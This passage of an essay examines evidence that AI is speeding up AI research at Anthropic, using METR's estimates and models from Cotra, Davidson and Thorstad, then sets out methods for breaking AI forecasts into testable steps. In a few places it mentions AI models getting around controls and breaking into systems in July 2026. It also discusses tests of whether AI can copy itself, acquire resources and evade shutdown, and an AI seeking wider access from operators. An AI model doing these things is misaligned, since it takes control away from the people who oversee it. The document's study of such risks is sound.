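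Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the rest of the work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was. The rest may well be harder, since a company would naturally start with the tasks that AI does best.

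Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgment by comparing its choice of next step with a person's at difficult moments from real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article describes the test as picking a better step than the researcher, but describes the score as matching the researcher's judgment. Only picking better steps would suggest that Claude could improve on the people it works with.

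### The bottleneck formula

A company can produce far more code without making much faster progress, because people still have to decide what to build, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Human attention had become the bottleneck, as even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People were building tools to keep track of the agents instead.

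Engineers use a simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much such a bottleneck matters. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up could never exceed tenfold.

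| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In this calculation, f is a share of the time that all the work used to take, so it differs from the share of code that Claude writes, which is 90%. If writing code once took a third of a research project's time, and Claude now writes 90% of the code instantly, f is 30% and the project goes only 1.4 times faster. Agents can also add to the work that they don't speed up. If the people on the 100-day project needed another 10 days to check what the agents had done, the project would take 29 days, and the speed-up would fall from 5.3 to about 3.4.

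If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and everything else went at the old pace, the formula implies that research would go about 1.4 times faster. A larger speed-up would mean that AI was also helping with the work people led, or that something other than AI was contributing.

### METR's estimate of the whole speed-up

METR tried to measure the speed of the whole development process at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

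The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

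METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. By this estimate, AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than 1.9 but still a very large effect for one tool to have on a whole field of research.

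Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because METR's reasons for it are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no other payment from the company. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

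Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate of the speedup was just under two, and METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97.

The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling of the pace when AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

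### Another explanation for the acceleration

The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist offers a good alternative to METR's explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI had begun large-scale training in reasoning and agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's pace has therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling may have come from the same change in training, made a year later.

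Independent data show that a new training method can have an effect this large. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability. On three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on tasks like that.

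METR's own figures are consistent with this explanation. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration at Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, which would make sense if other companies had already sped up during the earlier period. METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests. It accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025, and credits AI mainly with the continuing fast pace.

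The shape of the graph doesn't settle the question either. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in pace, though the internal models rule that out. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits well.

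If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training, its models should now improve faster than before, but at a steady pace. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising through 2027.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

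A model's abilities depend on the computing power available for training and on the algorithms that use it. Researchers improve only the algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's study, suggests that algorithms contribute perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

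Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, with the pace of discovery proportional to the square root of their product. Labour must then become four to nine times as productive for discovery to go two to three times as fast. Keeping up that pace requires a larger gain because the easiest discoveries come first, and Cotra settles on roughly tenfold.

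Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which fits Cotra's figure surprisingly well. But the two figures do not strongly confirm each other, because Cotra's starts from METR's disputed doubling and people are poor judges of their own productivity. *My picture of the present in AI* put the gain in engineering speed at only 1.6 times and the gain in overall progress at 1.15 to 1.2 times. If METR is right, AI research either sped up a great deal in a few months or was already much faster than informed outsiders thought.

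Cotra's square root gives a larger speed-up than the bottleneck formula. If labour and experiments each take half the time, and AI makes labour ten times as fast, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 1.8 and the square root gives 3.2. If AI makes labour a hundred times as fast, they give 2.0 and 10. The bottleneck formula treats waiting for experiments as a fixed delay, whereas Cotra assumes that researchers with more time to think can partly make up for scarce computing, for example by choosing better experiments.

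### The condition for an explosion

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. If it doubles the speed of research once and the speed then stays there, progress is twice as fast but does not keep accelerating. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to make the next at least as easy to get, even though the easy discoveries have already been made.

Economists express this as a return to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the quality of the software also doubles the amount of research it can do each month. The length of each doubling, compared with the one before, is then

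2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Total time if the first takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | Never more than about 14 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Never more than about 37 months |
| 1 | The same length | No limit |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | No limit |

In this model, progress explodes if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Real progress would reach a physical limit before the software became infinitely good, but a small difference in r decides whether progress explodes. The model also assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people still do a fixed 10% of the work at their old speed, the bottleneck formula limits the speed-up to tenfold, whatever r is.

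Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages and considers what METR's findings show about each. Better AI must supply more research labour, more labour must produce more effective research, and more research must produce better AI. Davidson finds the first stage much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in labour. He raises his estimate of the third stage's strength only slightly.

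The second stage is the main uncertainty. Davidson argues that progress has doubled without a matching acceleration in computing, and that this rules out the strictest view, that extra labour hardly helps when computing is scarce. This argument depends on which of METR's estimates is right. If experiments take half of research time and nothing can shorten them, algorithms can improve at most twice as fast. Doubling overall progress would require them to improve at least 2.3 times as fast, which exceeds that limit. METR's lower estimate, a 1.4-fold speedup in overall progress, is within the limit because it requires algorithms to improve only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

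Davidson concludes that an explosion "could go either way" and that computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may show their value only in very large training runs, which would slow research if companies could not keep building larger computers. Cotra is more alarmed, and writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding gains gives superintelligence within a year. That date assumes that gains will compound, which is disputed and which nobody has yet observed.

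### Computing and algorithms

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that even a country of geniuses would have to wait for experiments. In AI research, most of that wait is for computers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), partly supports both sides of the argument about how much this wait matters.

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than increases in computing to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Public estimates of their training computing have typically been too high. The larger role of algorithms makes an explosion more plausible, because AI can improve algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. It is also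 consistent with the view of METR, which was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration.

But Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because finding a better algorithm can take a great many trial runs even if the final model takes fairly little computing to train. An AI that thought of a thousand promising ideas a day would still need computing power to test them. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, where AI develops its successors without people, computing is the only remaining limit on the pace.

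### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most careful case against an explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a paper he first circulated in 2022. He does not deny that AI could help to improve AI. His target is the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become many times more intelligent than people, which requires fast growth to continue for a long time. He thinks a claim that strong needs strong evidence, and gives four main reasons to expect growth to slow:

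- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up with Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.
- Progress that needs several inputs slows to the pace of the scarcest one.
- Chips are approaching physical limits on size, and on the energy and money that people can spend on them.
- Huge increases in computing have often bought only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, computing power has had to grow exponentially for playing strength to rise in a straight line.

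Chalmers argued that small differences in ability between human designers lead to large differences in what they can design. Thorstad replies that this is evidence only about abilities near the human level, and an intelligence explosion would require the pattern to hold far beyond that level.

The first reason is true but doesn't settle the matter, because ideas can get harder to find and still be easy enough to find for an explosion. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings. In roughly the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced nearly five doublings of the transistor count, far above the level at which the feedback loop would accelerate.

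However, r may be much lower for AI software than for chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth reviewed the evidence and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The estimates are uncertain partly because AI companies increased their computing power and staff at the same time. If much of the progress came from the extra computing power, adding researchers, human or artificial, would achieve less than past records suggest.

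The chess example depends on the rating scale, which is usually logarithmic. Each equal rise in rating multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor. Whether that growth counts as slow or fast depends partly on the choice of units, and intelligence has no known natural unit.

Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits have held up better. METR saw nothing that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year, but Thorstad is questioning growth over a much longer period, and Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. If software alone could improve quickly, chip limits would matter less at first and more once the software had made good use of the existing chips.

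### Good's four steps in 2026

Good's argument begins with a machine that surpasses the cleverest people at every intellectual activity, and no such machine exists. His second step is that designing machines is an intellectual activity a machine could do. That step now has direct support, since AI writes most of Anthropic's code and leads part of its research.

His third step, that machines could design better machines than people can, has only partial support. AI is helping people improve AI faster than they did before, but it is not yet a better designer than they are. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

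Nobody has measured the fourth step, in which each generation of machines designs a better one and progress keeps accelerating. METR found that twelve months brought roughly as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace, which is a single increase in speed. A further increase in the next twelve months would be evidence for the fourth step if computing grew no faster than before and AI did more of the work.

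## How to keep the technical and the speculative parts of a forecast apart

Good's argument is easy to check because it divides into steps that a reader can accept or doubt one at a time. Most forecasters run such claims together, so their readers have to separate them. Researchers who study prediction have worked out most of a procedure for doing this:

1. Give the claim a date and a resolution criterion.
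2. Ask what kind of claim it is and what method could support it.
3. Check whether a possibility in one sentence has become a fact in the next.
4. Break the claim into steps, estimate each one, and mark it as measured, extended from a trend, or conjectured.
5. Look for events in the next few years that would change minds on both sides.

Every part of this procedure can go wrong, sometimes in ways that make a forecast look sounder than it is.

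### Give the claim a date and a test

The forecast "AI will soon take over AI research" can hardly turn out false, because "soon" sets no deadline and "take over" has no agreed meaning. A forecaster could instead predict that by 31 December 2028 an outside evaluator will report that AI leads more than half of the research and development at one of the largest AI companies. People could still disagree about what "leads" means, but they would know when to check the forecast.

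Armstrong and colleagues, whose 2014 paper supplies much of this procedure, look for a checkable claim even in abstract philosophy. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible. Any consistent logical system that includes arithmetic contains a true statement about itself that it cannot prove, but Lucas thought people can see that such statements are true. He set no limit on what machines could do, so it is hard to say what observation would count against his claim. Armstrong and colleagues derive from his idea the more modest prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

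Engineers can check that claim, but Lucas might not have accepted it as his view. A checkable claim is often weaker than what the forecaster meant. Extracting one also lets partisans cheat, since a critic can exaggerate the forecast and a supporter can make it so mild that it is bound to come true.

Forecasters can give very different answers to even a precise question depending on its wording. The 2023 survey of AI researchers was still the most recent large one in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Its median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than the one for the full automation of labour. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates ought to be fairly close. Sarma and colleagues read the labour question as also requiring employers to use the machines, which could account for some of the gap.

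Different wordings of the same definition still moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys was about as large: the median date for outperforming people at every task came forward by 13 years, over a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of experts who had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked them what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will and thinks that otherwise no one will, although they expect different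 outcomes.

Wording matters most for small risks. In another of the institute's surveys, published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Anyone collecting estimates should ask the same question in at least two ways, because a large gap between the answers shows that people don't have a settled estimate.

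### Ask what kind of claim it is

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types. Some give a date or an outcome, as when Turing estimated how well machines would do at his test by 2000. Scenarios describe what would follow from some development, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI were cheap to copy. A plan is a claim that a particular method would work, such as Kurzweil's claim about scanning the brain. The rest raise problems or make general statements about AI, such as Bostrom's claim that very different goals call for the same means.

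Armstrong and colleagues also list six methods that forecasters use. The examples in the table are from the debates about AI and its history.

| Method | What the forecaster does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Works out the result from known causes | The Los Alamos calculation about setting fire to the atmosphere |
| Non-causal model | Extends a pattern without explaining it | Moore's law |
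| Outside view | Treats the case as one of a group of similar cases | Comparing AI with electricity |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from general principles | Bostrom's orthogonality thesis |
| Expert judgement | Uses experience to fill gaps in the reasoning | Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk |
| Non-expert judgement | Fills the gaps without relevant experience | A famous historian's date for AGI |

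The method has to suit the type of claim. A philosophical argument may show that a danger is possible, but it can't show when the danger will arise. If a forecaster attaches a date to such an argument, the date must have come from somewhere else, usually a trend or a hunch.

Expert judgement is hard to avoid and hard to check. Studies of experts in many fields have found that accuracy depends mostly on the task. Experts do well when they repeat a task often, get quick feedback and can divide the problem into parts. People who predict human-level AI may wait decades for feedback, but they can still divide up the problem. Armstrong and colleagues note that experts often do better by designing a simple model and using its answer than by relying on their own judgement. For forecasts from outside the field, they suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber had written them.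 If that changes how convincing a forecast seems, the reader was judging it partly by its author's reputation.

They also separate progress that needs only effort and money, which project managers can often predict quite well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that has been unsolved since the nineteenth century, and they ask how anyone would predict its solution. If human-level AI depends on ideas that are as hard to find, forecasters should allow for much larger errors in any date they give.

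A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing what causes it, so trends need a separate check. Armstrong and colleagues propose imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. The economist Robin Hanson predicted an AI revolution from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. Those revolutions could have come at very different times if the climate had been different or Europe had had less coal, so their spacing is poor evidence about the next one. Moore's law does better on this check, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it. The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 probably falls between the two, because it may depend on when companies began training models to reason.

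This classification shows what supports a forecast, but it is a poor predictor of whether the forecast will be right. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop were leading experts with practical experience of computers, and they had divided their problem carefully. Dreyfus was an outsider who relied on philosophy and on the field's earlier disappointments. Armstrong and colleagues admit that the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable than his by every reasonable measure, but they turned out much worse.

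### Put the "if" back

Forecasters can also make speculation look like fact by the way they build an argument. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, described in *If and Then* (2007) how this happened in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto warned that the science was advancing faster than its ethics and called for work to close the gap. Some ethicists responded by discussing technologies that did not exist. Nordmann developed his criticism after a 2006 conference in Oxford on extending life and enhancing people.

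An "if and then" argument starts with something that might become possible and ends with a consequence that demands action now. By the end, the speaker has dropped the "if", and in Nordmann's words "an imagined future overwhelms the present". His clearest example starts from the reasonable claim that if medicine could ever defeat ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some advocates moved from there to the claim that anyone who objects to ageing research today is complicit in murder, however remote its success may be.

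Extrapolating a trend can also hide a shift from technical results to speculation. According to notes from a workshop on connecting brains to machines, paralysed patients could spell out 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, compared with 2 bits a minute in 2002. The notes also contained a forecast that, "assuming a similar rate of progress", patients might communicate at nearly the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that selecting letters by concentrating is not an early form of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend towards thought transmission to extrapolate.

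A forecast about AI might start with an "if" and then drop it, as in "If AI learns to run companies, most jobs will disappear. Governments must therefore decide now how to support a population without work." The forecaster can fix this by putting the "if" back, preferably with a probability. A 20% chance of AI running most companies by 2040 would be a good reason to study the problem now, but a weaker reason to rebuild the tax system around it.

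Nordmann took the criticism too far with Bostrom, who had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann read this as treating uncertain outcomes as equally likely, and called the prospect incredible. But Bostrom did not say the odds were even, and the possibility has turned out to be well worth considering.

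Nordmann also worried that speculation uses up a limited supply of ethical concern. Hoes and Gilardi found no such limit when they measured public worry about AI, though the working time of ethicists and officials is certainly limited. Nordmann and Rip repeated the warning against "speculative ethics" in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009). Grunwald, who writes on the philosophy of technology, seems to have the best answer. He accepted that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, as long as people make clear what sort of knowledge it is and don't treat it as applied ethics.

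Putting the "if" back into a forecast doesn't remove the reason to prepare. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. But no government can prepare for everything imaginable, so planners still need at least a rough idea of which possibilities are more likely.

### Break the claim into conditional steps

One way to get a rough probability is to divide a forecast into steps that each depend on the earlier ones. The table does this for the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The numbers are made up to show the method, and each is the probability of a step given that everything in the rows above it has happened.

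| Step | Probability | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far better than people at nearly every intellectual task | 0.8 | Extended: test scores and time horizons have risen quickly, mostly on tasks with checkable answers |
| People let such AI act with little supervision and wide access to computers and money | 0.6 | Extended: agents at Anthropic already produce more than the staff can read |
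| Some of this AI pursues goals that conflict with human survival | 0.5 | Conjectured: models have got around controls, but nobody has shown a lasting goal of this kind |
| People fail to stop it | 0.4 | Conjectured |
| The result is extinction and not a lesser disaster | 0.5 | Conjectured |

The overall probability is the product of the five:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.048, or about 5%

None of these steps counts as measured. An event that has already happened has a probability of 1, so including it doesn't change the product. The break-ins of July 2026 are facts, but here they are only evidence about future behaviour. A forecast can therefore cite many true facts and still depend entirely on extrapolation and conjecture.

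The next step is to vary the probability with the least support, which is arguably the one about the goals of a machine that nobody has built. If it is 0.05, the total falls to about 0.5%, and if it is 0.9, the total rises to nearly 9%. Setting all three conjectured probabilities to 0.1 gives a risk of about 0.05%, and setting them all to 0.9 gives 35%. Quoting "5%" without that range would make the estimate look far more exact than it is.

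Splitting a claim into steps can also make the estimate too low. Suppose a sceptic divides "people fail to stop it" into five parts: nobody notices in time, governments can't agree on a response, the response comes late, it doesn't work, and the backup plan fails too. If the sceptic gives each part a probability of 0.6, which seems generous, the product is about 0.08, compared with the original 0.4. The total risk drops from about 5% to less than 1%, although the sceptic has learned nothing new.

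The mistake is treating the later parts as independent of the earlier ones. If nobody notices the danger in time, the response will almost certainly come late. With 0.6 for the first part and 0.9 for each of the others, the product is 0.39, almost exactly the original figure. Anyone who uses this method should ask how surprising each step would be if everything before it had already gone wrong.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. A terrorist might use AI to design a disease, or AI might help to start a nuclear war, without any machine having goals of its own. If two other routes had independent risks of 3% and 2%, the total would be

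1 − (0.952 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 0.095

or about 9.5%, nearly double the risk from the first route.

People who expect disaster can misuse the method just as easily. They might list five things that must go right for humanity to survive and give each an 80% chance, which leaves only a 33% chance of survival. Forecasters can check for this mistake by working out the chances of disaster and survival separately, since the two should add up to 100%. Here 5% and 33% add up to only 38%, so at least one of the lists must have left out routes or set its probabilities too low.

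### Find questions that would change minds

Since people can disagree widely about conjectured steps, it helps to find earlier events that bear on them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an unusually thorough attempt in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, after the 2022 tournament, they brought together 11 people sceptical about catastrophe from AI and 11 worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

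The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The definition is precise, but nobody could confirm such a collapse until the million years were over.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments explain little of even this small change. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

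The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might change people's minds. They turned 33 into forecasts of about ten minutes each and studied four in more depth. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was to happen by 2030 and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it did. These are some of the median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: sceptics | Chance it happens: worried | Risk of catastrophe if it does: sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it does: worried |
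|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
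| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| American economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% |

The question about copying, resources and evasion did the most to bring the groups together, but for a typical pair, with estimates of 0.2% and 22.9%, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. If evaluators found these abilities, the pair would disagree more, because the worried person's estimate would rise much further than the sceptic's. The expected narrowing comes mainly from the chance that evaluators find nothing by 2030 and the worried person lowers their estimate a little.

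For both the worried group and the sceptics, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the worried group's figure would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would not change. The two groups clearly disagree partly because they trust different experts, and a test result alone won't remove that part of the disagreement.

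Most of the questions run until 2030, so nobody can yet say which group forecast better. The event in the mathematics question appears to have happened already, unless the question's detailed criteria exclude the results of 2026. Both groups had thought it unlikely, though the sceptics had given it twice the probability that the worried group did. Both had said it would barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 break-ins bear on the question about evasion but don't settle it, because breaking into another company's systems is not the same as surviving there independently.

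The groups gave similar chances that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields: 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. If every catastrophe requires such AI, the final estimates imply a risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group once it exists. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about what happens after such AI exists. The groups disagreed partly about speed. The median year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI, and the worried group 40%.

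The search for near-term questions has a mathematical limit. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore assign at most a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 1% or more, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So they can't expect any question about 2030 to change their mind very much.

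The study was also small, and its organisers chose participants for their opposing views. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the worried ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked readers to suggest better questions, and a larger group might find some.

### Use fiction to suggest tests

Some steps in a forecast depend on how people will treat machines that don't exist yet. Fiction can help by supplying situations for researchers to test. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) quote the novelist Frederik Pohl's remark that good science fiction should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". They propose placing people in controlled simulations of a future technology and measuring what they do.

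Their own example is the driverless car. From 2016 they asked people how such a car should choose between victims when it could not avoid a crash. People wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but they wanted to buy ones that put passengers first. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. No carmaker was selling a fully autonomous car, but the experiments showed a conflict that regulators would have to deal with.

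Long before AI agents were common, other researchers found that people cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with another person, because they thought exploiting a machine was acceptable. In other experiments, people obeyed a robot boss.

Experiments could provide evidence for the step in a forecast where people fail to stop a dangerous AI. Researchers could put experienced operators in a simulated control room, have an AI ask for wider access and give plausible reasons, and count how many operators agree. They could then add a deadline or a warning from a colleague and see whether that number changes. The number who agreed would be a measurement, but applying it to a superintelligence would still be an extrapolation.

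Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their experiments is that they become relevant only if the imagined world arrives, whereas ordinary experiments become less relevant as the world changes. People may also behave differently when nothing real is at stake. And the method can't show whether anyone will build the technology, so a convincing simulation of life with a superintelligence would not be evidence that one is coming.

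Fiction can suggest theories as well as experiments. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) uses stories to find things that general intelligence might need, but keeps a suggestion only if at least two independent fields of research support it. This rule is sensible for forecasters too, because it lets them take ideas from novels without counting the novels as evidence.

### What current forecasts still lack

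Forecasters who follow all this advice will still be short of evidence. In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues call the methods for forecasting AGI immature. Very few long-range forecasts can be checked yet, so nobody knows how well calibrated the forecasters are (whether events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time). Outsiders can't continuously track what AI companies' models can do, and few independent researchers have tested the influential forecasting models. Such tests matter because they can find errors, as when an outsider worked through the code for *AI 2027* and found problems that were then corrected.

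Sarma and colleagues want researchers outside the AI companies to do this kind of checking routinely. They also want more people from other fields, such as historians of technology, to challenge assumptions that AI forecasters share.

Most forecasts also don't help anyone decide what to do. A government that knows a disaster has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular law would reduce that to 10% or 19%. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate the risk with and without a policy. The 22 participants in the 2023 collaboration came close to this, but their estimates also showed how hard it is to do well. When they estimated the risk after new regulation, many seem to have treated the regulation partly as a sign that AI had become alarming, rather than considering only the effect of the regulation itself, which is what a government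 would need to know.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on events that would force planners to reconsider. Their examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 suggests that one company could pass half fairly soon. But Anthropic made that estimate itself, so planners who choose such a trigger should settle beforehand who will measure it and how much human supervision work can involve and still count as automated.
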